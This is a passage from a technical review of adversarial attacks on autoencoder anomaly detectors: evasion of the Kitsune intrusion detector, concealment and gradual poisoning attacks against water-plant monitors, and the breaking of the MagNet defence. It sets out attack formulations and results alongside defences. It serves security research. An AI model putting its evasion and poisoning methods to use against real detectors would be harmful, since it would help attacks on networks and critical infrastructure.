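The two labels are probably swapped. Clements and colleagues explain that one goal was harder because the threshold lies much closer to the harmless data than to the malicious data. That makes it easy to push a harmless input over the threshold and hard to bring a malicious one back under it. The sizes of the changes also fit this reading. The elastic-net attack changed about one statistic, but by around 4.5 times its training range, and a sigmoid network cannot reproduce such a value. After tuning, the attack changed an average of only 1.01 statistics. If the labels are swapped, changing about one statistic was enough to cause a false alarm, while hiding a malicious packet took changes to about nine.

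On either reading, an attacker who can set the statistics freely succeeds every time with the two stronger methods. FGSM changes every input by the same amount, so the sum of the absolute changes divided by their Euclidean length equals the square root of the number of inputs. That ratio is ten in the figures for FGSM, which implies that this version of Kitsune had 100 inputs instead of 115.

### Why the changed statistics may match no traffic

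Clements and colleagues argue that an attacker who understands how Kitsune calculates its statistics could craft traffic that produces the required values. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the size of a change to the statistics does not indicate how much the traffic would have to change or how that would affect the victim's computer.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019), in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, explain what makes traffic different from images. Someone can change one pixel and leave the rest alone, but the statistics of a connection depend on each other. For example,

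average gap between packets = duration / (number of packets − 1)

A connection with 11 packets in 10 seconds has an average gap of 1 second. Reducing the average to 0.1 seconds without changing the duration takes 101 packets, which also changes the packet rate and the amount of data. An attack that changes one of Kitsune's statistics and holds the others fixed is even less realistic, because Kitsune computes each statistic over five time spans and a single packet affects all five. The attacker also does not control the victim's replies, which contribute to many of the statistics.

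As in any problem-space attack, the altered traffic must also stay valid and useful to the attacker. Traffic that violates the network's rules breaks the connection. A password-guessing attack that evades the detector by making only one guess a day is probably useless.

Many studies do not meet these requirements. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, classifies 60 percent of attack methods as white-box and finds that most studies ignored the constraints on traffic features. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that several black-box proposals depend on querying the target detector and considers such access unlikely in practice.

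### Attacks that alter the traffic itself

Hashemi and colleagues assumed an attacker who sits outside the victim's network, uses no more machines than the original attack did, and can only change the timing and packaging of their own traffic or add packets that the victim ignores. The attacker also has a full copy of the detector on which to test every change before sending anything. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) cites the study as an example of assuming an attacker who knows everything about the target.

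Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and altered the first 25,000 packets of each attack in CICIDS2017. Kitsune's average detection rate across the attacks fell from 43.6 to 16.6 percent, not far above the 10 percent that flagging packets at random would catch. But they had replaced Kitsune's autoencoders with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model of the density of normal data, because it detected more at that false-alarm rate. Their result therefore shows that real traffic can move Kitsune's statistics towards normal values, but not how easily such traffic can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

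In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) attack autoencoder-based detectors, assuming an attacker who sees neither the detector's weights nor its output. The attacker trains a substitute model on their own harmless traffic, uses it to find statistics that are close to the attack traffic's but would pass as normal, and searches for permitted changes that bring the attack traffic close to those target statistics. The attacker can add packets but cannot delete or reorder the original ones. In the main tests, they could add at most half as many packets as the original attack contained, and the altered attack could last at most five times as long.

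The table shows the share of malicious packets that Kitsune detected before the changes and missed afterwards. The columns differ in how many of Kitsune's statistics the attacker knew.

| Malicious traffic | None known | Half known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet (Mirai malware scanning for devices) | 83.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Fuzzing (random commands sent to find weaknesses) | 82.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
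| Port scan | 35.6% | 72.7% | 97.7% |
| Flood of device announcements | 53.2% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Password guessing | 49.5% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| Flood from many machines | 33.1% | 41.2% | 55.9% |

Han and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows nothing about the features remains very effective, because not knowing them shrinks the average drop in a packet's score by less than 20 points. Their figures do not support this for port scans, where the drop shrinks by 28 points and the evasion rate falls from 97.7 to 35.6 percent. Knowing the features clearly helps, though Kitsune's are published, so an attacker can learn them.

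The flood from many machines was the hardest to hide. The changes reduced its scores by more than 99.99 percent on average, but the original scores were many orders of magnitude larger than those of the other attacks. After a 99.99 percent cut, a score 100,000 times the threshold is still ten times the threshold. This is expected with bounded sigmoid outputs, since such a flood pushes counts and rates far beyond their training range.

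Some of the evasion has little to do with the neural network. Randomly spreading out the botnet's packets, with no substitute model, hid 63.3 percent of them from Kitsune, though this hid only 13.7 percent of the multi-machine flood. The new attack also beat a white-box attack on the same traffic, with an evasion rate of 99.4 percent for the botnet compared with 95.0 percent. A white-box attacker can always do at least as well if its search is good enough, so the gap mostly reflects a weak white-box search.

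The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of model. With Kitsune's features, Kitsune's autoencoders missed 99.4 percent of the altered botnet packets, while an isolation forest, an older anomaly detector built from random decision trees, missed 33.6 percent. The same autoencoders missed only 38.9 percent when Han and colleagues gave them features calculated over whole connections. One reason may be that Kitsune divides its features into groups, each with its own small autoencoder. The 10 percent of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups, so changing a few features could lower the errors of many autoencoders.

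Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a simulated network to check whether the attacks still worked. The scans found the same devices, and the other attacks also kept their effect, although the floods delivered less traffic per second. Taking up to five times as long may matter little for a scan, but it weakens a flood considerably, so the detector limits the damage even when the flood evades detection.

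These rates are measured per packet, not per intrusion. The botnet test contained 8,079 malicious packets, so at an evasion rate of 99.4 percent, up to 47 still raise an alarm. A single alarm might be enough for an analyst to detect the intrusion, if false alarms are rare enough that someone checks. The attacker also needs harmless traffic that resembles the victim's to train the substitute model. An intruder who already controls a device on the network can collect this traffic, but an outsider may have to guess what normal traffic there looks like.

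### Removing features and hiding inputs at random

Han and colleagues tested three defences on Kitsune. Adversarial training, this time on disguised attacks with the correct label, helped little and unreliably. It makes it harder to find target statistics that pass as normal, but does nothing about features that are easy to change by altering traffic. Keeping only the 80 percent of features ranked highest by a standard selection method helped in some cases. The best defence was to run the attack on their own detector and delete the fifth of features that moved furthest towards the attacker's target. This cut the evasion rate by more than 50 percent in most cases and changed the F1 score by no more than 5 percent. However, the features to delete depend on the simulated attack, and an attacker with other ways of changing traffic might move different ones.

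Hashemi and Keller changed the training instead. Their detector, RePO, is a denoising autoencoder that sees only part of each input. For N training inputs, it minimizes

(1/N) × Σ ‖F(xᵢ ⊙ rᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where F is the network and rᵢ is a random mask of zeros and ones that blanks out 75 percent of the input xᵢ on average. Each input holds 29 values from the headers of 20 consecutive packets, or 580 values, so the network has to predict all of them from about 145. It can't do this by copying. It has to know how the parts of harmless traffic fit together, which should make malicious traffic harder to rebuild.

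The detector masks the input again when it scores a packet. A single mask can happen to hide the values most useful for reconstructing the packet, which gives harmless traffic a large error. The full version, RePO+, therefore applies 100 masks, splits the results into five groups of 20, and sums the lowest error from each group. Because the masks are random, a crafted packet that evades the attacker's copy of the detector may not evade the real one.

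| Detector | Detected, no evasion, 1% false alarms | Detected under attack, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune with autoencoders | 5.7% | – |
| Kitsune with Gaussian mixture | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| RePO+ | 34.8% | 62.1% |

At the 10 percent false-alarm rate, the attack lowered the detection rate of RePO+ by 2.4 points and that of Kitsune with the Gaussian mixture by 26.7. The comparison again leaves out Kitsune's autoencoders, so it doesn't measure how much more robust RePO+ is than an ordinary autoencoder. The detectors also take different inputs, with RePO+ using values straight from packet headers, which may account for some of the gap.

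Random masks protect less against an attacker who prepares for them, because someone with a copy of the network can draw many sets of masks and look for changes that work on nearly all of them. Hashemi and Keller instead adapted an attack on Kitsune that accepts a change as soon as it works on the local copy. RePO+ is also slow when it scores every packet. It processed 3,285 packets a second on a powerful graphics card, fewer than Kitsune processed on a Raspberry Pi. Scoring blocks of 20 packets at a time raised this to 65,700 without reducing detection.

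### An image attack that fades when saved as packets

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) examines PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues that tries to make changes to a detector's input features convertible into real traffic. PANDA writes 235 consecutive packets as a black-and-white image with one row per packet and one column per bit. A program can convert the image back into packets, so the attacker can use a gradient attack from computer vision. The attack changes only the 32 columns that record the time between packets. The target is a convolutional autoencoder trained on harmless traffic, with its detection threshold set at the 95th percentile of the training errors.

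The attack evaded the autoencoder while the images stayed in the computer's memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as ordinary packet recordings and read them back, the reconstruction error returned almost to that of the undisguised attack. Saving the traffic undid much of the calculated change because packet recordings store times in whole microseconds and time has to move forward. The attack also moves a bit from 0 or 1 to 0.5, a value that no packet can contain. Every altered image must therefore correspond to packets that can exist, as well as being convertible back into packets.

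Bunzel and Siwakoti still treat the threat as real and propose two detectors for disguised traffic. One measures how much of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. On camera traffic, the average share was about 4 percent for unaltered traffic and 32 percent for disguised traffic. For one kind of eavesdropping attack, the shares were closer, at 12 and 19 percent. With the threshold at 16 percent, this detector caught 99.7 percent of 39,058 disguised windows (images of 235 packets each) overall and raised two false alarms. However, it caught only 28 and 24 percent of disguised windows for two attacks on a smart light bulb.

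The other detector is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits of unaltered traffic. It caught 98.6 percent of 1,342 disguised windows, again with almost no false alarms.

Neither result shows that the defence would stop a working evasion. The error-share detector ran on the in-memory images, which nobody could send over a network unchanged. The timing autoencoder ran on saved recordings, whose errors had mostly returned to levels the original detector already flags. Both detectors look only at timing, because that is all PANDA changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the attacker doesn't know about the detectors. They note that an attacker who altered other parts of the packets and kept the timing close to normal could get past both.

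## Hiding attacks from water-plant monitors

Network detectors convert packets into numbers before scoring them, but a water-plant detector reads numbers directly from the plant's instruments, such as tank levels, flows, pressures and pump states. An attacker who can alter those readings has no conversion step to work around. Hiding an attack is still difficult because a plant has dozens of sensors whose readings depend on one another, and an attacker usually controls only some of them.

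Small computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the plant. Each PLC reads the sensors in its area, switches pumps and valves, and reports the readings to a central supervisory system (SCADA), which passes them to the detector. Suppose an attacker keeps a pump running until a tank overflows. The level and the inflow become abnormal, and a detector trained on normal operation should raise an alarm. To prevent the alarm, the attacker alters some readings between the PLC and the supervisory system, so the plant looks normal to the control room while the tank overflows.

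### A limit on how many readings can change

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, call this a concealment attack. They attacked an existing open-source autoencoder for water networks, which estimates the current readings from those of the last few time steps. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. To avoid alarms over brief spikes, the detector averages the error over a short window before comparing it with the threshold.

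The attacker looks for changes δ that solve

minimize (1/n) × Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))², with at most k of the n changes different from zero

where x̂ is the detector's estimate after the change. Attacks on images allowed every pixel to change by a small amount. Here a few readings can change a great deal, but the others must stay as they are. The attacker must also finish each calculation before the next reading is due.

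Erba and colleagues compare two attackers. At each time step, the white-box attacker searches for values of the readings it controls, within their normal ranges, that bring the reconstruction error below the threshold. The black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general type and never queries it. It records normal readings, trains its own autoencoder on them, and uses that autoencoder to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones. This works only if the attacker's autoencoder reconstructs anomalies badly, so the outlier reconstruction that undermines a detector would also undermine the attack.

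The baseline is a replay attack, in which the attacker substitutes readings recorded at the same time of day during normal operation.

### Results on two water networks

The first dataset, BATADAL, comes from a competition on detecting attacks on water networks. It contains 43 simulated readings every 15 minutes, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The competition's attack data already included readings altered by hand to hide attacks, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without the alterations. The second, WADI, comes from a physical testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Erba and colleagues used 82 readings per second from two of its three stages, covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days.

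The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent on both.

| Dataset | Readings the attacker can change | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
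| BATADAL | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL | Those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI | Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On WADI, the white-box attacker lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 readings. This result depends on having the right four. For the rows with a fixed number of readings, Erba and colleagues gave the attacker the ones that an unrestricted attack had changed most often. The rows for one PLC are more realistic, because an intruder who breaks into a remote pumping station gets only the sensors connected there. Under that restriction, the white-box attack did equally well on WADI, while the black-box attack was weaker but still roughly halved recall.

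An attacker who can see and change only the compromised PLC's readings does slightly worse. In that case, the black-box attack left recall at 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The attack also needs little data on BATADAL, where training it on 5 percent of the normal recordings lowered recall to 0.22. For WADI, the same paper reports recall at 5 percent as 0.24 in the main text but 0.50 in an appendix, so it is unclear how much data the attack needs there.

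These recalls are computed per time step, so they don't show how many of the 15 attacks on WADI raised no alarm. With a recall of 0.12, the detector still flags about one step in eight during an attack, compared with one in a hundred during normal operation. An operator may therefore still see an alarm, though it could look like a passing fault.

The black-box attack took 2 to 5 milliseconds per time step, far less than the interval between readings. The white-box search averaged 0.60 seconds per step on WADI, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some steps probably took longer than the one second available.

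### Why replay raises the error and a learned disguise lowers it

A partial replay can make an attack easier to detect because the sensors' readings move together. The two-thermometer detector extends to three pressure sensors on one pipe. In normal operation the three agree, and the autoencoder replaces each reading with their average. At this hour yesterday, demand was low and all three read 1. Today demand is high, so all three should read −1, but the attacker has disturbed the pipe near the third sensor, which reads 0.5.

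| What the detector receives | Readings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The undisguised attack | (−1, −1, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| Yesterday's value for the third sensor | (−1, −1, 1) | 0.89 |
| Yesterday's values for all three | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| A learned value for the third sensor | (−1, −1, −0.5) | 0.06 |
| The best value for the third sensor | (−1, −1, −1) | 0 |

Yesterday's value was perfectly normal yesterday, but it contradicts what the other two sensors report today. Replaying all three removes the contradiction.

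The black-box attacker's network in this example also averages its inputs. Given the undisguised readings, it returns −0.5 for each sensor, and the attacker sends that value in place of the third reading. The error falls from 0.50 to 0.06, but not to zero, because the abnormal reading itself pulled the average upwards. The white-box attacker can find −1, which removes the error. Both attacks work because they calculate the false value from the other sensors' current readings.

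The same model predicts how many readings a replay must cover. If n sensors normally agree and the attacker replaces k of them with old values that differ from today's by d, the replay alone causes an error of

d² × (k/n) × (1 − k/n)

This is zero when k is 0 or n, and largest when k is n/2. Real sensors agree only partly, but the measured recalls follow a similar pattern. Recall under replay peaked at 0.94 with 25 of 43 readings on BATADAL and at 0.89 with 30 of 82 on WADI.

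Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95 percent of the readings, which fits the results on BATADAL but is too strong for WADI. On BATADAL, replaying 35 of the 43 readings gave a recall of 0.69, above the 0.60 without concealment. On WADI, replay raised recall above its original level only when it covered between 15 and 60 readings. Replaying 70 of the 82 lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen readings lowered it to 0.44, presumably because those four carried most of the anomaly.

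### Other detectors and a physical test

Because the black-box attack imitates the plant rather than a particular detector, it should also work on detectors with other designs. Erba and colleagues tested this on BATADAL with two other networks trained to predict normal readings: an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information forward from earlier time steps, and a convolutional network (CNN). When the attacker could change every reading, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the CNN. When the attacker could change only four readings, recall fell to 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the CNN.

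Erba and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the type of detector. The evidence comes from three networks trained on the same simulated plant with the same loss. A detector that didn't rely on deviations from learned normal behaviour might react differently.

Erba and colleagues also installed the autoencoder in the WADI testbed and trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 readings every 10 seconds. In seven undisturbed hours it raised two false alarms of 10 minutes each. They then disturbed the process in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when nothing concealed them, and none when either attack did. The test shows that the calculations keep up with a running plant, but both attackers could change every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the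 plant's communications.

### Anomalies in the training data

Hiding an attack leaves the detector unchanged, but anomalies in the training data, planted or accidental, change what it learns to reconstruct. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) measured this effect on MNIST digits in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with a 32-unit bottleneck on a set of images that was 95 percent 0s, the normal digit, and 5 percent 2s.

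The error on the 0s fell quickly at first while the error on the 2s stayed higher. After a few hundred passes through the data, the order reversed, and the error on the 2s fell faster. When training converged, after more than 4,000 passes, the network reconstructed both digits equally well.

Beggel and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. With squared error, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the gap between its pixels and their reconstructions. Suppose the training set has 95 normal images and 5 anomalies. At the start, when the typical gap is 1 for every image, the normal images have a total influence of 95 and the anomalies 5. Later the gap might be 0.01 for normal images and 0.5 for anomalies. The totals are then 0.95 and 2.5, so the anomalies have more influence than the normal images.

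Stopping training early avoids this stage, but the network has not yet learned the normal digits well either. Making the network smaller has a similar drawback.

Overfitting is a more likely main cause of this autoencoder's poor performance than contamination. After thousands of passes, the network reproduces its training images much better than new ones, so a threshold taken from the training errors is too low for new normal images. This fits the decline on new images, which came more from false alarms on normal digits than from missed anomalies. If contamination were the main problem, reducing it tenfold should have helped. Beggel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed, and the plain autoencoder scored 0.69 with 1 percent of anomalies in the training set and 0.68 with 0.1 percent.

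Their remedy removes suspicious images during training. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, in which a second network pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution, here a two-dimensional bell curve, so normal images should cluster near the centre. Despite its name, this method is not a defence against attackers. An outlier detector then marks about 2 percent of the codes as suspect, and training continues without those images. After ten rounds, a last stage trains the network to reconstruct the most suspicious images badly.

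| Normal digit 0, anomaly 2 | 1% of training set anomalous | 0.1% anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial autoencoder with removal | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain on digits came from the different autoencoder and the different score, which combines the reconstruction error with the position of the code. Removal mattered more when the anomalies resembled the normal class. With T-shirts as normal and pullovers as 1 percent of the training set, removal raised balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81. Removal also discards normal data. If every round removes 2 percent of the remaining images, ten rounds discard about 18 percent of the images, even when only 0.1 percent are anomalies.

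### Poisoning a monitor that keeps learning

A water plant's normal behaviour changes as demand shifts and equipment ages, so operators periodically retrain the detector on recent readings. This lets an attacker who controls a sensor poison the training data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies an attacker who falsifies a reading before it reaches the PLC, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. This can cause damage because the PLC will keep filling a full tank if its level sensor reads nearly empty. To cause harm, the reading must be far from the truth, which a detector would normally notice.

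The attacker therefore wants the detector to accept a particular false sequence after retraining. Written as an optimization problem, the attacker chooses poisoned readings P to

minimize the detector's error on the planned attack, using the weights that result from training on the clean data plus P

subject to two conditions. The poisoned readings must not raise an alarm themselves, because the operator retrains only on data that passed the detector, and the retrained detector must not raise false alarms on normal data. Kravchik and Shabtai assume a white-box attacker who also knows when retraining takes place. They tested two ways of choosing P. One moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack, and the other calculates how each change to the poison would affect the retrained weights.

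A simplified example shows why the drift has to be gradual. The detector's expected reading at a certain hour is 0, it accepts anything within 0.2 of that, and the attacker wants it to accept 0.9. A reading of 0.19 passes. If retraining moves the expected reading halfway towards the latest one, the expected reading becomes 0.095, and 0.285 now passes. If the attacker keeps each new reading 0.19 above the expected one, each retraining raises the expected reading by 0.095, so after eight retrainings it is 0.76 and the detector accepts 0.9. With a threshold of 0.1 and readings 0.09 above the expected one, getting 0.9 accepted takes 18 retrainings.

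Kravchik and Shabtai first concluded that autoencoders resist this attack. They used SWaT, recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant at the same university as WADI, with 51 readings per second over seven normal days and four days containing 36 attacks. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensors, and none could get past the detector at full size. Four got past it at a reduced size, including one that needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped that one, and adding two related readings to the model stopped the other three.

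Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai reached nearly the opposite result with similar methods in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They applied seven of the ten attacks to a detector that took three or four related readings as input. The table compares the two studies, and its last two columns give the number of poisoned samples the step-by-step method needed. Each sample is a stretch of readings long enough to follow the plant's normal cycle. The detector's sequence length is the number of consecutive time steps it reconstructs together.

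| Falsified tank level | First study, largest size hidden (original size) | Second study, sequence length 2 | Second study, sequence length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, raised slowly | None | 1 | 8 |
| Stage 3, set very high | None | 1 | 15 |
| Stage 3, lowered slowly | 0.55 (0.89) | 3 | Failed |
| Stage 4, set low | 0.35 (0.77), no poison needed | 11 | 39 |
| Stage 3, set very high (another attack) | None | 1 | 5 |
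| Stage 1, set high | 0.41 (0.58) | 2 | 19 |
| Stage 1, set very low | 0.41 (1.21) | 1 | 32 |

For both abrupt attacks on the stage 1 tank, the second study's detector used the same four readings that had stopped the poisoning in the first. Modelling a few more related sensors is therefore not a reliable protection. But the studies differ in several other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. The second study applied the attacks to normal recordings because the true readings during the original attacks were not available. It also scaled the data differently and limited the detector's output to between −1 and 1, while normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This leaves room for ordinary drift and also for some poison.

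The detector in the second study raised an alarm only if the largest gap between any reading and its reconstruction exceeded a threshold at every time step in a window. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, a three-step window with largest gaps of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.6 triggers no alarm, because the middle gap is below 0.2. This rule prevents alarms over short spikes, but it also means that a poisoned detector has to reconstruct only one step per window well to miss an attack.

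Kravchik and colleagues also found limits to the attack. On artificial signals, the poison was often several times larger than the original training set. Hiding a false value outside the normal range was harder than hiding one that was normal at another time of day. Each iteration took 28 to 84 seconds on a cloud computer, too slow for the attacker to adapt in real time. A poisoned sample has no effect until the operator retrains the detector. If a plant retrained once a week and each sample needed its own retraining, the 32 samples in the last row would take more than seven months, during which the plant's drift could undo part of the poisoning.

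Both studies used recorded data, which does not respond to an attack. In a real plant, the PLC also acts on the false readings during the poisoning. If the reported tank level is slightly wrong, a pump switches on at a different time, which changes flows and pressures that the attacker does not control. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to false readings. They argue that this response can make the poison easier to detect and the final attack weaker. The earlier sample counts may therefore be too favourable to the attacker.

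### Protecting the readings and the retraining

If every sensor signed its readings cryptographically, the supervisory system could reject any that changed in transit. Erba and colleagues expect full authentication to stop concealment at the plant level but impair normal operation. Many plants also use decades-old equipment that supports neither authentication nor encryption. An intruder could still alter the readings after the check, on the computer that runs the detector. Signatures also do not help when a sensor itself reports a false value, as in the poisoning studies, because the sensor would sign that value.

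The benefit of protecting only some of the sensors varies between datasets. When the white-box attacker controlled only two readings, recall was 0.52 on BATADAL, close to its original 0.60, but only 0.25 on WADI. These figures assume that the two readings are the ones most useful to the attacker. An engineer could run the same attack on the plant's own detector to find those readings and protect them first.

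A second kind of check uses known physics. The water level in a tank must rise at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. If a tank with a floor of 10 square metres takes in 30 cubic metres an hour and releases 10, its level must rise by 2 metres an hour. If the reported level stays steady, either it or one of the flow readings is false. Retraining doesn't change this rule, so slow poisoning doesn't weaken the check. An attacker who controls the level and both flow readings can still report a consistent set of false values, and Erba and colleagues note that earlier concealment attacks did this by solving the plant's equations.

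The supervisory system can also test the plant, for example by briefly changing a pump's speed at an unpredictable moment and checking that the pressures respond. Replayed readings would not contain the response. Erba and colleagues assume a supervisory system that only monitors, so their results do not apply to a plant tested this way.

For detectors that retrain, Kravchik and colleagues tested three changes:

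- Lowering the threshold meant that the attacker needed more poison, and some attacks became impossible. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms, a quarter of the value they had used by default.
- Longer sequences also raised the cost of most attacks. The average F1 score for detecting all SWaT attacks fell only from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.824 with sequences of 40.
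- Two detectors with different sequence lengths, either of which could raise an alarm, were harder to poison than one. On artificial signals, hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 samples against the short detector, 5 against the long one and 62 against both.

The third test used only the step-by-step method, so an attacker who optimized the poison for both detectors might need fewer than 62 samples.

Retraining only on data that passed the current detector does not keep out the poison in these studies, which was designed to pass. Removing outliers from the training set, as Beggel and colleagues do, should catch accidental contamination better than this kind of poison, which stays close to data the detector already accepts. A stronger check would run new data through the original detector as well as the latest one. In the drift example, the current detector accepts the second poisoned reading, 0.285,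 because its expected value has moved to 0.095, but the original detector's expected value is still 0, so it would flag the reading. The original detector would also flag genuine changes in the plant, which are the reason for retraining, so someone would have to check whether the tank had really changed, for instance by measuring its level with an instrument not connected to the network.

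## An autoencoder guarding an image classifier: MagNet and its defeat

An attacker can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice and still make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Some researchers treat these altered images, called adversarial examples, as anomalies and place an autoencoder, trained on clean images, in front of the classifier. The system rejects any input the autoencoder reconstructs badly, or gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

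An ordinary photograph already has a low reconstruction error, so the attacker here has to change the classifier's answer without pushing the error above the threshold. Hiding a scratch from an inspection camera is a different task, because the image starts with a large error that the attacker has to lower.

### How MagNet rejects and repairs images

Meng and Chen (2017) proposed *MagNet*, the best-known defence of this kind. They assume that normal images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface and that adversarial examples lie off it. MagNet's detectors reject images far from the surface, and its reformer, another autoencoder, replaces the remaining images with their reconstructions.

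The two-thermometer detector illustrates the idea. It reconstructs both readings as their average and rejects errors above 0.05. Suppose a classifier reads the same thermometers and answers "warm" when this score is positive:

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5 × (x₁ − x₂)

On normal readings the second term is close to zero, so the classifier is usually right. The reading (1, 1) scores 1, and an attacker who changes it to (0.85, 1.15) lowers the score to −0.5. The altered reading has an error of 0.0225, so the detector accepts it, but the reformer turns it back into (1, 1) and the classifier outputs "warm" again. If the attacker changes the reading further, to (0.5, 1.5), the error is 0.25 and the detector rejects it.

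Without the defence, the attacker can reach a score of zero by moving the reading a distance of 0.14. With it, the attacker has to bring the average itself down to zero, a distance of 1.41, and by then the thermometers no longer indicate warm water. The defence works so well because the example's autoencoder returns the nearest normal point and its classifier makes no mistakes on normal points, neither of which is guaranteed with real networks.

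Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error, so MagNet adds a detector that compares the classifier's output for the image with its output for the reconstruction. The two should be nearly the same for a clean image. The detector measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. When the classifier is very confident, the divergence can be tiny even if the classifier's scores differ a lot. With two classes, if the leading class's score is ahead by 20 for the image and by 10 for the reconstruction, both probabilities are almost exactly 1 and the divergence is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the divergence becomes 0.018, about a thousand times larger.

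### The results that Meng and Chen reported

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against an attacker who knows all the classifier's weights but not the defence's. They count an image as handled correctly if MagNet rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly after the repair. The table shows the percentage of images handled correctly under four of the attacks they tried.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
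|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, small Euclidean change | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, small change to every pixel | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels changed | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images slightly for digits, from 99.4 to 99.1 percent, and more for CIFAR-10, from 90.6 to 86.8 percent.

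An attacker who also knew the defence's weights could treat the reformer and classifier as one network, and every adversarial example made this way fooled the reformer. Meng and Chen considered this attack very hard to stop, so they tried to keep the weights unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders together and picked one at random for use. To make the eight differ, they trained them on

Σ MSE(x, Aᵢ(x)) − α × Σ MSE(Aᵢ(x), average of all eight reconstructions)

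where MSE is the mean squared error, Aᵢ is the i-th autoencoder, each sum runs over all eight, and α is 0.2. The second term rewards each network for departing from the average reconstruction.

On CIFAR-10, an image made to fool one of the eight autoencoders almost always succeeded when MagNet used that autoencoder, but the classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time when MagNet used another. When the autoencoder was chosen at random, accuracy was about 81 percent, roughly what one would expect if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight.

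This test used a weak attacker. The attacker crafted each image against only one autoencoder and pushed it barely past the classifier's decision boundary, so a slightly different autoencoder could undo the change. Meng and Chen pointed out that an attacker would have to fool the whole collection, but they did not test an attacker who tried. They also removed the detectors from the test, because the standard attack could handle only one network at a time. They acknowledged that their good results might be due to attacks that were not powerful enough.

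### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing test. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its weights. This attacker trains 32 autoencoders of their own and looks for an image x′ that fools all of them, by solving

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c × (classifier loss) + d × (detector loss)

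The first term keeps x′ close to the original image x. The two losses add up these amounts over the attacker's autoencoders:

- Classifier loss: the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants, both computed after the repair, but never less than −1.
- Detector loss: the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold, or zero if it does not.

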